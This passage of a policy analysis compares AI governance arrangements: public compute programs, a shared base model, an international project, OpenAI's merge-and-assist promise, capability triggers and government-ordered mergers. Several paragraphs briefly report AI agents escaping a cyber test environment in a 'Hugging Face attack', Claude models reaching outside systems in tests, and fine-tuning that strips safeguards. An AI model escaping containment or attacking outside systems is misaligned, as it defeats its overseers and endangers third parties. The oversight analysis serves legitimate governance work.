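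A planned American machine comes closer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These could provide as much computing power as more than 200,000 H100s. But Genesis would divide Solstice's computing time among many scientific projects.

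The difference in spending is just as large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly as much on compute and other infrastructure as the EU's entire public contribution to the gigafactories over several years. The five-year award for running NAIRR would cover about 17 hours of Anthropic's spending. Even the "CERN for AI" would spend €10–12 billion a year, while Anthropic is spending at a rate of about $18 billion a year. None of the public programs operating in late 2026 lets competing teams train a frontier model.

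### Deciding who gets time

A public body can allocate time by peer review, auction or quota, or by a mixture of them.

| Method | How a team gets time | Advantage | Problem for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts judge its proposal | Poor teams with good ideas can win | Slow, and the best reviewers may work for rivals |
| Auction | It offers the highest price | Quick, and raises money | The richest developers win |
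| Quota | It belongs to a group with a guaranteed share | Predictable and easy to explain | Can help followers catch up with the leader |

NAIRR uses peer review. Applicants write up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. They judge six things.

- Fit with the program's aims
- Readiness to start
- Technical feasibility
- Need for the resources
- The team's experience
- The estimate of how much compute the project requires

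A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful projects to machines. A company that donates compute could therefore learn about a competitor's plans, but applicants who ask only for government machines can hide their proposals from the companies. Applicants hear back within three months, which is reasonable for a university project but probably too slow for a laboratory that releases a new model every few weeks.

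Europe's bidders compete partly on the price per chip-hour they offer to public users. The public buyers can give away or resell the time, according to EuroHPC JU's June slides, so they could auction some of it. An auction would help pay for the machines, but most of the chip-hours would go to companies that already have plenty of chips, unless the operator limited how much each could buy.

Equal quotas of computing time seem fairer, but they could shrink the leader's lead and leave it less room for precautions. Tying quotas to safety could avoid this, for example by giving more computing time to teams whose earlier models had passed independent tests.

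### Security and conditions

A shared computer holds many teams' data and models, so a thief who gets past its outer defenses might reach several teams' work at once. The operator has to prevent rivals from accessing each other's files and its own staff from accessing any of them. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents that escape one team's test environment could also attack a competitor's training run on the same machines. A single well-funded operator might still provide better security than many small teams could provide for themselves.

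Existing security rules concentrate on foreign access. NAIRR's users must work in the United States for an eligible organization, but most of its machines do not require citizenship. In preliminary slides, EuroHPC JU proposes restricting gigafactory users to "like-minded countries" and keeping all data inside the EU. A body made up of one Commission representative and representatives of the funding governments would have to approve sensitive access agreements with foreign entities, major changes of ownership and changes to a site's strategic purpose. Large commercial customers, including American cloud companies, could still control their own share of the machines.

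NAIRR requires its users to publish what they produce. This suits small projects, because everyone benefits from research that the public paid for, but it could be dangerous at the frontier. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) argues that openness about safety measures is probably good, while openness about source code and science could make the race closer and leave less room for slow or costly precautions. A frontier program could require teams to publish their safety methods and let them keep the rest secret.

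### When results look dangerous

NAIRR's six review criteria don't cover whether a project could be dangerous, and the approvals listed for the gigafactories cover only foreign influence, ownership and purpose. These omissions matter little when the largest project uses a small fraction of the computing power of a frontier training run. A program that trained frontier models would need a procedure, agreed in advance, for assessing danger. It could have four steps.

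1. Any team that wants to do a training run above a certain size names the dangerous abilities its model might develop and agrees to tests during training.
2. If a test crosses a limit, the operator freezes the job and locks the model's weights so that the team cannot copy them elsewhere.
3. A panel with no members from rival teams decides within two weeks whether the run may continue, and under what conditions.
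4. The team can appeal to a court, but the job stays frozen during the appeal. Other users learn what they need to protect themselves, without the details that would help someone reproduce the result.

Locking the weights is the hardest step to enforce. A team that had already copied an earlier version could keep training it on private chips. It would have broken its contract, but without a law on private training, the worst penalty might be losing access to a machine it no longer needed.

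### Whether shared compute restrains a race

Suppose a developer needs 200,000 chips for three months to train its next model. It owns 150,000 and asks a public center for the other 50,000. If the center refuses because the project looks reckless, the developer can still train the model on its own chips in four months, so the refusal delays it by one month. If the law limited the developer to 50,000 private chips, the run would take a year without the center's help. A limit on the size of private training runs could prevent the run altogether.

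The United States has used its funding in a similar way to limit dangerous biology research. In October 2014 it paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to join voluntarily. The pause could still have a large effect because the government paid for much of the field's work. But governments pay for little frontier AI training, so withholding public chips would affect few of the most dangerous projects.

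Shared computing programs also depend heavily on the private companies they would need to restrain. Cloud companies can suspend their donations to NAIRR, and AMD takes about half of Lux. Genesis gives scientists access to frontier models through a gateway described by FedScoop, but the companies still decide how to build those models.

Public computing power could also increase the number of competing teams. The EU wants its gigafactories to support frontier training, and a European developer with 100,000 chips might become a serious competitor. That developer might be more careful than the others, but public funding does not guarantee it.

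The effect of public computing power depends on how widely the operator shares it. One team with all 100,000 chips could repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in 13 days, while each of 50 teams with an equal share would need about 21 months. A program that spreads its computing time widely creates many capable researchers but hardly any new frontier developers, while one that concentrates it on a national champion adds a competitor at the frontier but does much less to broaden access. Politicians who promise both should explain how they will divide the computing time.

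The strongest reply is that a public developer could replace private ones if governments capped private compute at the same time. A cap would be politically difficult, and it could leave companies paying for chips they had committed to rent but were not allowed to use. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* rates incumbents' openness to a CERN-style AGI project as low. A national cap would also not restrict foreign developers, and a secret data center would be much harder to find than a secret particle collider.

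An international body could cover more of the world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a project run by several countries would be more legitimate than an American one and would restrain each member's power. But Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that international organizations are often slow, and that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep its secrets. Teams that shared only a computer would have fewer secrets in common than members of a joint project, because each team could keep its methods to itself, but they would still have to trust the people who ran the computer.

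### A verdict on shared compute

By the survival standard, today's public computing programs make little difference to the race because they are too small to create frontier developers or stop existing ones. They contribute mainly by supporting safety research outside the companies. NAIRR's first call for projects in 2024 emphasized safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its 2026 priorities include AI security and interpretability along with using AI to speed up science. Reserving a fixed share of public chips for safety research would cost little and would not require limiting private companies.

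A frontier-scale program without a cap would probably be worse than a small one, because it would add competitors without being able to stop the others. If a cap covered every leading developer, shared compute would be one of the strongest intermediate arrangements for survival. The operator could halt dangerous runs quickly, make every team take the same precautions and limit the number of risky attempts, though it would still need good tests to know when to intervene.

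Shared compute does well on legitimacy while it is small. Legislatures approve the money, reviewers apply published criteria, and people who could never afford a cluster can build AI, not just use it. Outsiders benefit less, because NAIRR serves people working in the United States and the gigafactories mainly serve Europe.

A cap on private compute would change this judgment, because every developer would then depend on whoever ran the public machines. A government that controlled the operator could deny compute to its critics or keep the best chips for itself. Using several operators in different countries, setting fixed terms for their managers, and allowing appeals of rejected applications for compute would reduce this danger and help keep the competing teams independent.

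## One shared base model sold by many competing companies

With a shared base model, one organization does the largest part of the training, and many companies adapt the result and compete to sell it, whereas teams on a shared public computer still train separate models. Customers can choose between products, but every product is built on the same model, and the organization that trained it decides when to release a better one.

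### Pre-training, fine-tuning and sale

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. During pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge and uses a great deal of compute. During post-training, they refine this base model by fine-tuning it for particular uses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

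A company can then sell the finished model by running it on its own servers and charging for each request (API access), or by handing over the weights. It can cut off an API customer at any time, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over.

Some companies already sell products built on another developer's base model. Cursor, a programming tool company, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot called it an authorized commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Cursor could have chosen a different base model, but it would have no such choice if only one company developed them.

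### A project that may only pre-train and test

In a 2024 comparison, Forethought suggested limiting a single Western project to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with private companies. A comment in the Forethought discussion thread gives more detail.

- The project pre-trains models and tests them for catastrophic risks.
- It may do whatever post-training those jobs require, which includes building AI agents for its own research.
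- It may do nothing else, and outsiders monitor it closely.
- More than five companies fine-tune the models, build products, sell API access and check that each use is safe.
- Nobody else in the West may increase the effective compute used in pre-training. Effective compute means compute adjusted for better training methods.

The project could not spend profits on lobbying or decide how people use its models. The American electricity grid provides some support for the ban on selling to users. Many utilities owned power lines and sold electricity over them, so they had a reason to keep rival sellers off the lines. In 1996 federal regulators required them to carry rivals' power on the same terms as their own. The regulators tightened the rules in 2007 because owners could still discriminate. A project with no products of its own would have less reason to favor one seller over another.

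The ban would not stop the project from overcharging the companies it supplies, because they would have no other supplier. A regulator would have to set the wholesale price, as regulators do for power lines. It would also have the harder job of deciding which models the project must share. If "near the frontier" could mean last year's model, the project could obey the rule and still keep a large lead.

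### Access rules for a leading developer

A government could instead let several developers pre-train and stop the leader from getting too far ahead. Forethought's researchers suggest combining outside oversight with two rules. The leader would have to provide cheap API access to models close to its best, and sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The researchers judge, without a formal calculation, that such measures could make the leader very unlikely to gain enough power to dominate everyone else if governments implement them well. They add that the leader would still be hugely powerful.

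The lead that the second rule allows depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader has to sell something like its best model from a year ago. Forethought's researchers elsewhere consider a much faster scenario, in which training methods become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Tenfold growth would then take about ten weeks, so the rule would leave the leader a ten-week head start when it most needed time for safety work.

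The rule would probably have no effect today. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, by Epoch AI's estimate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, four months is only about a twofold gap, so rivals can already download better models than the leader would have to sell. The rule would start to matter if one developer pulled far ahead. It would also need an inspector, because only the leader knows how efficient its training methods are, and the leader could share less by understating that efficiency.

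### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would centralize frontier training under several governments. He models his plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefits of an international project come from giving America's partners real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

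**Membership.** The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China might join later. Companies and any other country could buy shares.

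**What it centralizes.** Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in Biden's executive order on AI. They would also have to accept oversight to ensure that the model did not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain a big enough lead that it could slow down later.

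Private companies such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind would do the work under contract, and anyone could train models below the threshold. The members would vote on whether to release a model, share its weights or let companies commercialize it. The plan therefore allows a market in adapted models but does not guarantee one.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

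If companies bought the entire 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68%, and could reach two-thirds alone. Under the second condition, it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out this condition, so it might give the allies no veto.

He adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down any data center. If the technology allows, each founder would hold an encrypted piece of the model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model.

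Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted API access, a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty. The members would shut other countries out of trade in AI.

MacAskill's later Forethought note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, proposes a narrower monopoly, covering only very large training runs that aim to produce dangerous abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research or chip design. Companies could still build powerful models for forecasting, policy advice or negotiating agreements, perhaps with subsidies. MacAskill thinks governments could enforce this without defining every forbidden ability, just as they prosecute financial fraud without listing every form of it.

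A reader of the note doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI research. A model that writes good software can also help build AI, so a strict ban might cover ordinary programming assistants, while a loose one might miss the models that worry MacAskill.

| Arrangement | Who may pre-train the largest models | What other companies receive | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training project | One project | Near-frontier models to adapt and sell | Outside monitors |
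| Access rules | Any developer | Cheap API access, and the leader's older weights | Outside overseers |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, and anyone it approves | Whatever the members vote to release | Member governments |
| MacAskill's narrower version | Any developer, except for dangerous abilities | Freedom to build other models | The international project |

### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat's structure was quite similar to a shared base model. Its members jointly owned the satellites, which private companies built under competitive contracts, and each member could run its own ground stations. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the first satellite went up in 1965 and the network reached every continent in 1969, just five years after the founders signed interim agreements.

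The United States began with about 60% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and the American company that managed the system gave up that role by 1979.

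The United States was the strongest member and gave up control as it had promised, which is encouraging for MacAskill's plan. But it had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and owning satellites did not make it strong enough to ignore its partners. Forethought's researchers concede that if AGI increased American dominance, the United States might be less willing to give up control.

Armed forces also built their own satellite systems instead of relying on Intelsat. They would probably want their own AI models too, and an exemption for them could create a second frontier project with less oversight than the first.

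### Would the project keep to its limits?

The weakest part of the proposal is that the pre-training project, like any single project, could ignore its limits once it had become very powerful. According to the comment that sets out the proposal, someone needs to work out whether the limits would hold.

The exception for research agents makes the problem worse. MacAskill considers automated AI research the most worrying ability because it could lead to extremely fast progress, yet the proposal allows the project to use it. The project could follow every rule about sales and lobbying while its agents built much stronger models, and those models could give it less reason to keep following the rules.

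A separate body should therefore approve any use of these agents and control the project's chips. The companies that adapt the models could provide another check because they would have the skills to notice a hidden loyalty, but they would need more than ordinary API access to look for one.

### A race in the later stages of training

The proposal would end the Western race in pre-training, but companies could still compete by spending more on post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning used about 17% of the compute in one developer's full training pipeline, not counting some of the data generation. It predicts that this share will grow.

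Cursor has gone much further. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model. Composer 2's successor uses the same base, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training. These figures imply that Cursor's own training grew from about three times the base model's compute to nearly six times. They come from Cursor and describe a model specialized for programming, so they do not show that post-training alone could produce AGI.

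The best evidence that the base still matters comes from experiments with very small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With little compute, using nearly all of it for pre-training worked better. As the amount grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in one model rose from 5% to 32%. For larger models, more reinforcement learning barely improved one of the main scores. If the same pattern holds for commercial models, sharing a strong base would make later training a better investment for every company that received it.

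The boundary between the stages is also unclear. Cursor's work on Kimi included what Moonshot calls "continued pretraining", which means training a finished base model on more data. A company could use this to get around a ban on pre-training. The law would therefore have to limit all large training runs, including reinforcement learning, or require approval for them. The body that approved them would need many of the powers of a licensing authority.

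Companies that adapt a shared base model may also come to want one of their own. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. A monopoly on pre-training would forbid this, so companies in Cursor's position would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

### Copies of the weights

Giving companies the weights weakens the security advantage of having one project. Suppose the project and five companies each have a 10% chance of losing the weights to thieves in a given year. If only the project has a copy, the risk of theft is 10%. If all six have copies, the risk of at least one theft is about 47%, assuming the thefts are independent.

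Companies could adapt the shared model on someone else's servers instead of holding their own copies. Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and lets customers train them. An independent host could store the shared model's weights under strict security and keep each company's work hidden from the project and the company's competitors.

Companies could still misuse a securely hosted model. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards or add abilities that the base model lacked, and MacAskill lists this as one of the main risks of his narrower plan. Before sharing each model, the project would have to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks to find out the worst a customer could do with it. Companies would also have to submit heavily modified versions for new tests.

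### A verdict on the shared base model

By the survival standard, a pre-training project is better than open competition if the law also covers later training. The project removes one of the main reasons for Western companies to rush and reduces the number of dangerous pre-training runs. Overseers can also halt work on the next base model by stopping that one project. But if the tests miss a flaw in the base model, every product built on the model will have it, and there may be no independent Western model to help contain the damage. Without limits on later training, the project might give every competitor a better starting point for a new race.

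Access rules do less for survival, because they let the race continue and shorten the leader's head start. They are more useful against a developer that hoards its best models. MacAskill's international project could do more than either, since it would cover several countries and could slow down, but a merger of that size might push China to race harder.

By the legitimacy standard, a shared base model is better than a single project that sells everything itself, because many companies can build on the model and customers can switch sellers. But everyone still depends on the same base developer, so a regulator with its own staff and a way to shut down the project's computers needs to enforce the developer's promises. MacAskill's plan gives some foreign governments a voice, though the eight other founders would hold only 15% of the shares, and most of the world would have to either accept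 the project's terms or be excluded from AI trade.

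## Promises to merge or assist when a capability threshold is reached

Developers could stay separate for now and promise to combine if one of them comes close to AGI. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

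### What became of OpenAI's promise

In 2019, about a year after OpenAI made the promise, Microsoft invested in the company. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made keeping the promise his top safety demand for the deal. Sam Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, according to a New Yorker report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. He now runs OpenAI's closest rival, so he is not a neutral witness.

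In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The company's December 2024 plan to restructure as a more ordinary business did not mention it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to review the restructuring, then insisted that the new company keep the Charter.

The Delaware and California documents differ slightly on OpenAI's Charter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits OpenAI only to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles" it will use. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the California agreement.

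In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, welcomed this as a renewed commitment. It also warned that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which sets a company's basic rules. The clause is not in the certificate.

OpenAI still publishes the Charter but has stopped emphasizing the clause. Its newer statement of principles, *Our principles* by Altman (2026), does not mention stepping aside for a rival, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it does not require OpenAI to give up the race. According to the newsletter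 Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's report, insiders no longer think the Charter guides the company's behavior. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI whether it remains committed to the clause and how it would carry it out.

### Stopping, pooling, assisting and merging

The Charter contains no mention of a merger, although people often call its promise the "merge and assist" clause. A developer can yield to another in at least four ways.

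| Step | What the yielding developer does | What it keeps | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halts its own frontier training | Its staff, chips, models and perhaps its products | Yes, after losing some time |
| Pooling compute | Lends chips to the other project | Its staff, models and independence | Yes, when the loan ends |
| Assisting | Sends researchers, methods and perhaps model weights | Its ownership and independence | Partly, because the other project keeps what it has learned |
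| Merging | Becomes part of one company | Nothing separate | Hardly |

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing and to assist. Microsoft's veto reportedly covered only mergers, so OpenAI could still have halted its training and lent its researchers to a rival. Amodei's figure of eighty percent makes sense only if he thought assistance without a merger was unrealistic. He may have been right, since a company that stops competing also loses the revenue that pays for its staff and chips. The Charter does not specify whether OpenAI would have to stop selling ChatGPT as well as stop training new models.

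### The five parts of a trigger

A workable trigger needs an indicator, a judge, an action, an appeal process and a way to reverse the action. The Charter specifies the action and suggests an indicator.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's Charter | A more complete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What has to happen | A better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | Agreed tests that every member's models take |
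| Judge | Who decides that it has happened | Not stated | A panel that no member can dismiss |
| Action | Who must do what, and by when | Stop competing and start assisting | A pause within days, with larger steps later |
| Appeal | Who can overrule the judge | Not stated | A court or arbitrator, while the pause continues |
| Reversal | How the arrangement ends | Not stated | The pause lapses unless the panel renews it |

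A two-year forecast works as an indicator if one project is far ahead. In a close race, several developers could have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and the clause has no rule for near ties. A developer that did not want to yield could also claim that the leader was not "safety-conscious". Anthropic could have said this about OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could have cited tests in which Claude models also reached outside systems.

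Recent proposals use measurements instead of forecasts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits on AI capability relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Developers would set it partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it mostly reflects pre-training. A model that became dangerous through reinforcement learning might score no better than before, so the other evaluations OpenAI mentions would have to catch it.

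A promise to merge or assist at a capability threshold depends on who judges whether the threshold has been reached. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had an AGI trigger, and its history is discouraging. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's own board decided that its AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when the prospect seemed remote, but by 2025 the two companies were fighting over it.

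According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a later version of the contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profits, but a dangerous model might earn nothing if its developer used it only internally. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and that he personally thought AGI had arrived. This trigger concerned money, and safety promises might last better, but both companies accepted the trigger while it seemed distant and bargained it away as it came closer.

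Judges inside a company can also miss warning signs. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the cyber test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. The committee is a better candidate to judge when a threshold has been reached, but its members are part-time directors and it appears to have no dedicated staff.

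### How often the alarm would be wrong

Even an honest judge with a good test will raise many false alarms if few models have crossed the danger threshold. Suppose 5% of the models tested have crossed it, and the test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 models, it will flag 45 of the 50 that have crossed and 95 of the 950 that have not. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are real.

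The panel could run a second test on the flagged models, and then a third. The table shows the average result if all three tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

| | Models that have crossed | Models that have not | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 50 | 950 | |
| Flagged once | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Flagged twice | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Flagged three times | 36.5 | 1 | 97% |

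Requiring three alarms removes nearly all false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real crossings. Tests that look for the same warning signs will share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

A sensible trigger would therefore require more evidence for steps that are harder to undo. One alarm could justify a pause of a few weeks, since an unnecessary pause only delays work. A second alarm could justify pooling compute for safety work or lending researchers. Merging on the first alarm would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a justified merger were more than about twice the harm of an unnecessary one. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might think this condition is met, but a pause would provide much of the same protection while the panel ran more tests.

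Frequent releases make false alarms more likely. At the recent pace of twelve releases in six weeks, the test would have a 72% chance of flagging at least one model even if none had crossed the threshold. If every alarm caused a merger, false alarms alone would probably combine the industry into a single project within a couple of months.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If half the tested models had really crossed the threshold, 90% of first alarms would be real. The panel should therefore consider other evidence, such as how much a developer's AI has sped up its own research. It should also expect developers to influence the result, since a company may exaggerate its progress to get its rivals' help or hide it to avoid a pause.

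### Why a developer would keep the promise

A company gives up the most by yielding when it is close to the rewards of building AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic are also fierce rivals. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in late 2022 Altman learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and ordered his staff to speed up a competing product, which became ChatGPT. The chief executive of Arena, an AI evaluation company, called the relationship "all-out war".

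Rivals could still both gain from a merger. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of reaching AGI first and a follower has a 20% chance. Racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and merging would cut this to 10%. If they race, the follower can expect 14% of the prize and the leader 56%. In a merged company, the follower would need about 16% of the shares to do equally well, and the leader about 62%. They could bargain over the remaining 22%.

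If the follower is overconfident and thinks its chance of winning is 50%, it will want at least 39% of the shares. The leader will still want at least 62%, so no division satisfies both and the deal fails. The companies would find it easier to agree on shares years earlier, when nobody knows who will be ahead.

If developers swapped equity so that each owned a large part of the others, the losers would share in the winner's profits, which would also reduce the enmity that makes races dangerous. A promise of assistance without shared ownership might make the race worse, since the leader would gain its rivals' researchers as well as the prize. But Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would ban developers from holding such stakes in each other, and an equity stake is worth little if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts.

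A contract between developers would let each one sue if another broke its promise. Courts rarely force people to work for someone against their will, so a judge would be more likely to award damages than to order researchers to help a rival. The contract could avoid this problem by covering assets, for example by placing some chip leases with an independent trustee who would transfer them when the panel reported that the threshold had been crossed.

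Company law is another obstacle to a merger. In 2003 Delaware's highest court refused to enforce a merger agreement that left the board no way to accept a better offer. A prior shareholder vote might help, because Delaware lets the terms of a merger depend on outside facts, which could include a panel's finding. But shareholders would have to approve specific partners and terms, and many would refuse to give up their company's chance of winning.

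OpenAI's unusual structure could make it easier for the company to yield to a rival. When its directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. If the decision to assist a rival counts as a safety issue, investors' losses would not be a legal reason to refuse. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The nonprofit must approve any merger that amounts to selling the company, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

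But the people making the decision have conflicting interests. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Two-thirds of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

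California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, four months after it happened, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state has shown that it will take OpenAI to court, but a lawsuit would probably take too long to matter if OpenAI refused to yield when a rival was close to AGI.

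### OpenAI's Astra model reaches the Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework. This trigger differs from the Charter's because it concerns OpenAI's own model and requires nothing of its rivals.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's framework required the company to stop development once it judged that a model had reached the Critical level in cyber, biological and chemical research, or AI research. The framework did not list the safeguards for such a model, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level.

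1. In August it paused some training and testing as Astra approached the Critical level. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and an updated framework.
2. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run.
3. In early September it classified Astra as Critical, without having updated the framework, and launched it on 3 September.
4. Later that month it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work.

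OpenAI did add protections, including isolated test environments, stronger security for model weights and more monitoring. If the framework's stop was meant to last only until adequate safeguards existed, the company could argue that it complied. But it was judging whether its safeguards were adequate before it had written the standards for doing so, which Not For Private Gain calls improvising.

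No merger followed, and no rule required one. The Charter applies when another project comes close to AGI first, not when OpenAI's own model crosses a threshold. The crossing could have triggered a promise to merge or assist only if Anthropic or Google had made one like OpenAI's and trusted OpenAI to be the safety-conscious leader. A merger would also have been a poor response to the danger, because Astra's hacking ability was a reason to test and contain the model, and giving its developer more chips and researchers would not have done that.

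OpenAI stopped some work twice without a court order, which is moderately encouraging about pauses. But the first pause was partial and the largest training run resumed within weeks, which is a reason not to rely on a company to judge itself. OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for standards that also bind its rivals.

### A verdict on triggered promises

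By the survival standard, the Charter clause improves very little on open competition, because it has no independent judge, binds only one company and would be hard to enforce in time. A staged trigger that covered every leading developer would be much better. It could pause all of them at the critical time and let them check one another until the evidence justified a larger step. A final merger could end the domestic race and reduce the number of dangerous training runs, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Combining the companies' staff and computers would also take months, so the pause would have to provide most of the protection.

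The legitimacy of a triggered merger depends on what people agreed to beforehand. Companies that published the terms years in advance would give legislatures and the public time to object, which is better than a hurried deal in a crisis. Shareholders, however, cannot consent for everyone else who would live under the merged project. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, which her office describes as "all of humanity", but only Delaware's voters elect her. After the merger, the public would have the same reasons to fear a coup as with any single project, and there would be fewer rivals to prevent one. Developers should therefore promise only pauses and assistance in advance, and leave the decision on any merger to a public authority that can refuse it.

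## Mergers ordered by a government

A government that can block a merger might also be able to order one. The United States has taken over private industries in wartime, and some AI researchers expect it to do something similar once officials consider AI dangerous enough. An order could bind a company that would break a voluntary promise to yield. But it would also put the most powerful AI under the control of the officials who gave the order, and the companies might be hard to separate afterwards.

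### From contract terms to public ownership

A government can control developers in several ways without merging them.

| Step | What the government does | What the companies keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on contracts | Buys AI only on its own terms | Everything, if they can do without the sales | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 |
| Board seats or equity | Votes on company decisions or vetoes some of them | Daily management and most of the profits | The federal stake in the chipmaker Intel |
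| Security control | Vets staff, classifies research and restricts who may use a model | Ownership and approved customers | Contractors that build nuclear weapons |
| Forced pooling of compute | Assigns chips to one project or a few | Ownership, but perhaps not frontier training | Rationing of steel and copper in the Second World War |
| Full nationalization | Buys or seizes the companies | Compensation | Conrail, which took over bankrupt railroads in 1976 |

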